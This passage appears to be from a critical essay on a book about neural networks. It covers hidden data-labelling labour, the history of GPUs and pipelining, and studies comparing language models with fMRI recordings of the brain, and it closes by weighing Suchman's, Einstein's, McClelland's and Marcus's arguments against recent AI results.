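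Such work has since become an industry. In September 2025 *Wired* reported that more than 200 contractors who evaluated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs. They worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, and their tasks included rating and rewriting the Gemini chatbot's answers. GlobalLogic required a master's degree or a doctorate for its "super rater" programme. The case partly confirms Lepage-Richer's account, because the chatbot's apparent intelligence depended partly on people in insecure jobs whom its users never saw. It also complicates what he says about deskilling, because the company wanted expert judgement and the raters had to use it.

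Dhaliwal's own work on hidden labour includes *The Cyber-Homunculus* (2022), which follows a tiny imaginary figure through 150 years of computing and racial capitalism, a term for the view that capitalism has depended on racial hierarchies. In both of his cases, a small, unseen agent does the thinking or the sorting. The first is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" in Turkish dress with a human player concealed inside. The second is Maxwell's Demon, from an 1867 thought experiment. The demon guards a small door between two containers of gas and lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so that one side heats up and the other cools without any apparent effort.

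Amazon named its online marketplace for small paid tasks Mechanical Turk, after the chess player. Workers there labelled the photographs of ImageNet, the collection behind the 2012 contest that made neural networks famous. The name does the opposite of what Suchman and Lepage-Richer complain about, because anyone who knows the story of the chess player can tell from it that people do the work. Those workers can evidently remain obscure anyway, which suggests that low pay, outsourcing and thin acknowledgements do more than vocabulary to keep them so.

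### Chips, addresses and supply chains

*Neural Networks* says little about the machines themselves. In their introduction, Dhaliwal and colleagues mention computing infrastructure "beyond the reach of most". Lepage-Richer refers in a few lines to expensive graphics processors, large databases and natural resources, and leaves the details to other scholars. The International Energy Agency gave an idea of the scale in 2025, when it estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption. It expected that figure to more than double by 2030, with AI as the main cause. (The totals include everything else that data centres do, such as storing files and streaming films.)

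In his other writings, Dhaliwal is interested in where computer designs come from. He told the University of Notre Dame, where he was then teaching, that he takes a computer apart and asks "what kind of thing in the world" each component replaces or changes. *Rendering*, a project description from UCHRI, a humanities institute at the University of California, gives a bolder version of his thesis, that ideas about race, class and gender enter the architecture of computers as well as the images they produce.

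One such design principle is the address. Dhaliwal (2022), in *On Addressability, or What Even Is Computation?*, argues that all computing depends on being able to identify and locate individual things, and he traces this technique to the origins of the modern disciplinary state. On this account, digital computers are a recent example of a technique also used in postal and civic addresses. Neural networks depend on it too, since a program can adjust a weight only if it can find where that weight is stored in memory. But any system that stores many separate items, such as a library, needs something like an address, so the shared principle doesn't establish how much the state influenced computing.

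Graphics processors (GPUs) are a main subject of his 2021 dissertation, *Rendering the Computer*. He returns to its argument in "The Infrastructural Unconscious", his chapter in Merkle and Siegert's *Reckoning with Everything* (2025). The chapter opens with pipelines for fossil fuels and captured carbon, and later turns to pipelining in computing. Suppose a processor carries out each instruction in three steps, each taking one clock tick. Four instructions take twelve ticks if it finishes each one before starting the next, but only six if it starts a new one every tick.

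Dhaliwal compares this to an assembly line. He points out that oil in a pipeline is the same throughout, whereas an assembly line handles different parts and actions, as a processor handles different instructions. He compares the graphics systems of the 1990s instead to supply chains, in which a leading firm directs suppliers who work at different rhythms. These systems turn the description of a scene into an image through many operations on different pieces of hardware and software. He observes that both the graphics systems and supply chains rose to prominence in the late twentieth century.

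The parallel is suggestive, but GPUs also have a technical explanation. A screen has millions of pixels, and a computer can work out the colour of many of them independently, so calculating them at the same time is faster. The sums in a layer of a neural network are independent in the same way, which is why a chip designed for drawing images also suits AI. Engineers would have had this reason to build such chips even under a very different economic system.

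His evidence from the early history is thin too. Dhaliwal's main example is the German engineer Konrad Zuse, who applied for a patent on a pipelined calculating machine in 1949 but never published on "pipelining" under that name. The archive's scan of the patent shows the word added in ink, but Dhaliwal does not know whether Zuse or a later reader wrote it. The closest term he finds in Zuse's own text is a German word for a feed or supply.

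In Merkle and Siegert's collection, Dhaliwal writes that the relationships he describes between technology and society are "not deterministic or causal", and he warns against mistaking interpretation for an account of causes. In a note he adds that he is being partly self-critical, and cites his two articles of 2022. This disclaimer makes his comparisons easier to accept as ways of looking at computers, but it leaves little support for the bolder thesis that social ideas entered a chip's design, which is a causal claim. A historian could support that thesis with a designer's notes, or with a design choice that made little technical sense but suited a prevailing idea about work.

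Dhaliwal does quote one person in the industry who drew such a comparison. In 1953 *Fortune* reported that Cuthbert Hurd, IBM's director of applied science, thought a computing machine was the most useful analogy for an assembly line. But Hurd was using the computer to explain the factory, so his remark does not show that the factory had shaped the computer.

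## Does the criticism stand up to what is known about brains and current AI?

In the book by Dhaliwal and colleagues, Suchman bases her biological argument on the work of Gillian Einstein, who heads a laboratory for cognitive neuroscience, gender and health at the University of Toronto. Suchman bases her technical argument mostly on Gary Marcus. Since she wrote, new evidence has appeared on how closely networks resemble brains and on what AI can do.

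### Einstein's neurons

Einstein's main complaint is that artificial networks leave out biological detail. In the visual cortex, she told Suchman, neuroscientists think they know which kinds of neurons each layer contains and where those neurons get their input and send their signals. A programmer can train a network by backpropagation without knowing such things about the units in the middle. Each brain region also receives input from other regions, which may be responding to something different, such as hormones. Hormones travel in the blood and affect many organs at once, so Einstein doubts that anyone can explain the brain without considering the rest of the body.

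Most of this is uncontroversial as biology. The units of an artificial network all do much the same calculation, and an ordinary network has no counterpart to a hormone. The point about backpropagation is weaker, because it concerns only what a programmer must know in advance. After training, researchers can read every weight and every unit's output, which no neuroscientist can do with a living human brain.

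Einstein's own research shows what she means by including the body. She worked with fourteen Somali-Canadian women in Toronto to study whether female genital cutting affects the whole nervous system, including how women walk and carry themselves. She treated the women as colleagues and began each conversation by saying she was interested in the woman's brain, not her genitals. According to Suchman, the results confirmed effects throughout the body. But standard pain scales, physiological measures and the women's own accounts did not correspond in any simple way, and the women did not regard themselves as disabled or unwell. Einstein acknowledges that the group was small. The study supports her view that pain involves the body and a person's culture as well as the brain, but it did not test whether artificial networks resemble brains in other respects.

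Einstein also says that a finding about one type of neuron in ageing female rats without ovaries reveals little about the same type in another rodent, let alone in humans. If scientists had always generalised this cautiously, Ramón y Cajal could not have learned about human brains by studying birds. Only some facts about neurons hold across species, and researchers can test whether any of them also hold for computer programs.

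### Predicting a brain scan from a language model

Researchers often test whether the numbers inside a model can predict a person's brain activity. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measured blood oxygen every two seconds as an indirect sign of brain activity.

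Yang and colleagues put the same text through BERT, a language model that represents each word as a list of 768 numbers at each of its twelve layers. They spread these numbers over the following seconds because blood flow responds slowly. For each brain region, they then fitted 768 weights so that the weighted sum of the numbers matched the recorded signal as closely as possible, penalizing large weights to avoid fitting noise. They fitted the weights on eight sections of the story and used them to predict the ninth, repeating this until they had left out each section once.

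The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals, which is 1 for a perfect match in shape and 0 for no linear relationship. If the prediction over four scans is 1, 2, 3, 2 and the recording is 2, 3, 5, 2, the correlation is 0.87. Real scores are much lower. When Yang and colleagues averaged over large brain networks, the highest score was 0.038. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the signal's variation that the prediction accounts for, which is about 0.14% here.

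In *TRIBE*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict four people's fMRI signals from the text, sound and pictures of the videos they watched. The average correlation between predicted and measured signals was 0.32 for a new season of *Friends*, after training on other seasons, and 0.21 for films the network had not been trained on. Scans are noisy, so even a perfect model would score well below 1, and the study corrected for this.

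To estimate the highest possible score, they compared recordings of people watching the same film twice. If the two recordings correlate at 0.2, for example, their formula gives a ceiling of √(2 ÷ (1 + 1/0.2)), or 0.577, and a raw score of 0.31 becomes 0.31 ÷ 0.577 = 0.54. Their actual corrected average was also 0.54. They describe this as 54% of the explainable variance, but 0.54 is a correlation, so the share of variance is its square, or about 30%.

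Results are better in the parts of the brain that handle language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a finding that the strongest language models explain close to 100% of the explainable variance there, but adds that this language network "is not the whole mind". d'Ascoli and colleagues also came close to their ceiling in regions for hearing and language.

These corrected scores cannot settle Einstein's objection, because researchers calculate the ceiling by counting anything that differs between two viewings of a film as noise. If a viewer was tired the second time, or her hormone levels had changed, the correction removes the effect of that difference. "Explainable" variance therefore excludes many of the bodily influences that Einstein wants to study.

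### Why a high score need not mean a shared mechanism

Activity in a model and a brain that receive the same story can rise and fall together even if they process it differently, just as a thermometer reading and an ice-cream seller's takings both rise in hot weather. To interpret a high score on this kind of comparison, we need to know what a model must have in common with a brain to achieve it.

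Yang and colleagues also tested fastText, which gives a word the same 300 numbers wherever it appears, so "bat" gets the same numbers whether it means the animal or the baseball bat. These fixed lists predicted brain activity as well as BERT or better in all three languages. Much of the score may therefore reflect which words people heard rather than how the model combined them.

In 46 of 416 brain regions, BERT's final layer, which takes account of context, did contain predictive information that its input layer lacked. Yang and colleagues may have underestimated the value of context, since they gave BERT only one sentence at a time, about fifteen words. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that scores kept improving as they gave their language model more preceding text, up to 1,024 words.

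Other researchers have deliberately broken the link between model and brain to see whether the scores stay high. One way is to shift the model's numbers in time, so that they keep their rhythm but no longer match the words the person is hearing. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied controls of this kind to three sets of recordings made with electrodes or magnetic sensors. Many results looked positive before the controls, but none of the 146 final comparisons passed all the tests. Jia says this is not a general verdict on language models. The tests were also so demanding that, in one dataset, even recordings from another person's brain failed to show the required pattern. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) similarly reports that data in which the correspondence had been destroyed still produced 83–92% of the original score.

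Still, the scores are not meaningless. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025), models trained on protein sequences scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest model trained on text reached 0.23. The models had the same training objective and largely the same design, so exposure to language made the difference. Lepori (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, found that a model's most general features explained brain responses best. We would expect the opposite if the match depended on odd details of one model. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that researchers used a model to choose sentences that would raise or lower activity in the language network, and that the sentences had the intended effect on new participants.

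Vision research shows most clearly that a model can predict brain activity without working the way the brain does. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. By one standard measure, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's recordings did. Yet models with very different designs and training got similar scores.

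Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter test. They used activity in one region of one person's brain to predict activity in every visual region of another person's brain, which gave each region a profile of strong and weak matches. These profiles were very similar from person to person. A model that works like the first visual area should share its profile, matching that area well and later areas less well. Every model fell short of the human profiles, and the family with the highest overall scores did particularly badly. They conclude that a model can predict brain activity well without being a good model of how the brain works.

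The same distinction applies to TRIBE's successor, which Meta (2026), in *Introducing TRIBE v2*, calls a "digital twin" of human neural activity. Meta trained it on recordings of more than 700 volunteers, and it can predict responses for people it has never seen. The Decoder reported in *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* that it often matched the typical response better than any single person's scan did. That result is impressive, but it does not make the program more like a brain. A single scan contains a lot of noise, and a program trained on hundreds of people can average much of it away.

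### The case for the comparison

The psychologist Jay McClelland, a leader of the 1980s connectionist revival, defends a deeper likeness in *The Emergent Mind* (2025), written with the computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri. According to New Books Network's summary, the book shows how a neural network can create a mind, "whether in humans or computers". McClelland is more careful in a Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute podcast interview, also titled *The Emergent Mind*. He calls the idea that the mind is nothing more than patterns of activity in such networks an "exciting possibility", and says that nobody yet fully understands how the mind becomes so coherent.

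McClelland bases his argument on what simple units can do together. Suppose a reader sees the letters W, O and R followed by a smudge that could be K or R. In the kind of network he built with David Rumelhart, the three clear letters activate a unit for the word WORK, which in turn increases the activation of the unit for K. The network has no rule for choosing K. McClelland thinks that much of human knowledge, including knowledge of language, is similarly stored in the strengths of connections.

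This gives him an answer to Einstein. He meant his units to share some properties of neurons, not to stand for individual ones, and every model leaves things out. The two therefore disagree about which details matter. Hormones may be irrelevant to explaining how a word helps us read a smudged letter but essential to explaining chronic pain.

McClelland also concedes that today's language models train on about 100,000 times as much language as a person meets in a lifetime, and that nobody knows how the brain learns so efficiently. He adds that signals in the brain travel in both directions between areas, while in current AI they mostly run forward from input to output. A chatbot reads its own earlier words before it writes the next one, but its later layers do not change what its earlier layers computed for a word. These concessions support Einstein's suspicion that backpropagation leaves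 out something important about brains.

Calling a program "brain-inspired" does not settle the matter either. In *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?*, Anna Bavaresco (2026) objects that the term could refer to the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, or to an area that processes simple visual features, and to single cells or whole populations of them. She argues that many such claims amount to saying that aeroplanes are like birds. She adds that when a brain-inspired program works, it is often hard to tell whether this is due to the inspiration or the engineering.

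Some researchers think the older dispute over whether the brain is a computer is largely about definitions. In computer science, a computer is any physical system that could carry out any algorithm, given enough time and memory. The brain literally is a computer in this sense, because a person with pencil and paper can follow any program step by step. In everyday speech, a computer is a manufactured device that works through instructions in order, which the brain clearly is not. This distinction would settle many arguments, but not the one between Einstein and McClelland. A laptop running a spreadsheet also meets the computer science definition, so meeting it does not show that a brain works like a neural network.

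### What has happened to Marcus's criticisms

Suchman takes most of her technical criticisms from two pieces by Marcus, published in 2018 and 2022. He argued that deep learning needed enormous numbers of examples and was brittle, meaning it failed on cases unlike its training data. He also complained that researchers competed on self-contained problems, such as games, that show little about how a system would perform in the open world.

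Marcus invented the word "schmister" to show what networks lacked. It means a sister over the age of ten but under twenty-one. A person who reads this definition knows at once whether they have a schmister, without seeing thousands of examples. Marcus attributed this to an ability to represent abstract relationships between "algebra-like variables". Suchman agrees that people don't need the examples but rejects his explanation, because the word made her think of her own "very lively and embodied sisters" rather than variables.

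The example is out of date as a test of machines, because current chatbots can apply a newly invented word from its definition alone. The complaint about data still applies in a different form, since chatbots can do this only after training on far more text than any person could read, as McClelland's comparison shows.

AI agents have also improved greatly at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The system still fell short on most projects, but clients had paid for these jobs, so it is no longer fair to say that networks succeed only in games and other artificial worlds. However, each project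 ends in a piece of work that someone can judge, and the index does not show how an agent would handle a job whose purpose changes over several years.

Marcus proposed combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. As evidence, he cited a symbol-based program's win in a 2021 contest based on the computer game NetHack. Suchman rejects this remedy because symbols also need a connection to the things they stand for. A database can record that Ann is Beth's sister without containing anything of what it is like to have a sister.

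But she also wrote that as the limits of deep learning became clear, "the only course available" to researchers who kept their basic assumptions was a partial return to symbols. That claim has held up poorly, because researchers greatly improved the networks through more training and better methods. Today's agents do write and run ordinary program code, which Marcus could call a hybrid. However, the networks learned to write that code through training, whereas he had recommended symbols partly so that people could build knowledge in by hand.

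### An objection that does not depend on failure

The book's reception shows how easily readers can mistake Suchman's argument for a prediction that AI will fail. Robert Maddox-Harle reviewed the book for the art and science journal *Leonardo* in July 2024. He found it well written but "rather disappointing" and not really relevant to the current surge in AI, although he thought Suchman's chapter "saves the book in this regard". He wanted at least two more chapters on the technology itself.

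In Maddox-Harle's summary, Einstein argues that number-crunching will never imitate human intelligence. In the remarks Suchman quotes, Einstein discusses how to model a brain and makes no such prediction. Maddox-Harle also says the chapter compares a cognitivist approach with a symbolic one, but Suchman considers both symbolic AI and neural networks cognitivist.

Suchman uses "cognitivism" to mean the theory that intelligence consists of representations in the brain or mind that correspond to a world outside it. She holds instead that people think through their bodies, their relationships and the practices they share. McClelland, who spent his career opposing the rule-based view of the mind, fits her description of a cognitivist well. He told the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute that whenever we have an experience, "we're representing something in our minds". Suchman has therefore identified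 a real assumption that the two rival schools of AI share.

Part of her objection is factual. If human reasoning depends on living among other people, a program without a body or a social life should struggle with work that draws on that experience. Many freelance projects draw on it. A designer, for example, has to judge what a client will like. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% is therefore evidence against a strong version of her view.

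She could reply that the network learned from things people had written and made in the course of their lives, so its success depends on the practices she has in mind. This is a good reply, but by making it she would concede that a program can learn a great deal of practical knowledge from records alone. A system that learned to do such work with hardly any human material would be stronger evidence against her. Programs have mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves, but those games have fixed rules and a clear winner.

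The rest of her objection concerns what the word "intelligence" should mean. If intelligence is by definition something people do together in a shared history, no test score can refute her. But then she also should not treat the failures of neural networks, such as their brittleness, as evidence against cognitivism.

Einstein's views also support the criticism less than Suchman's chapter suggests. She insists that the brain is inseparable from the body and the world, yet she told Suchman, "I believe behavior is organized by brain circuits." She is less bothered by a change in the brain with no visible effect on behaviour than by a change in behaviour with no visible cause in the brain, and a cognitivist could agree with her about that.
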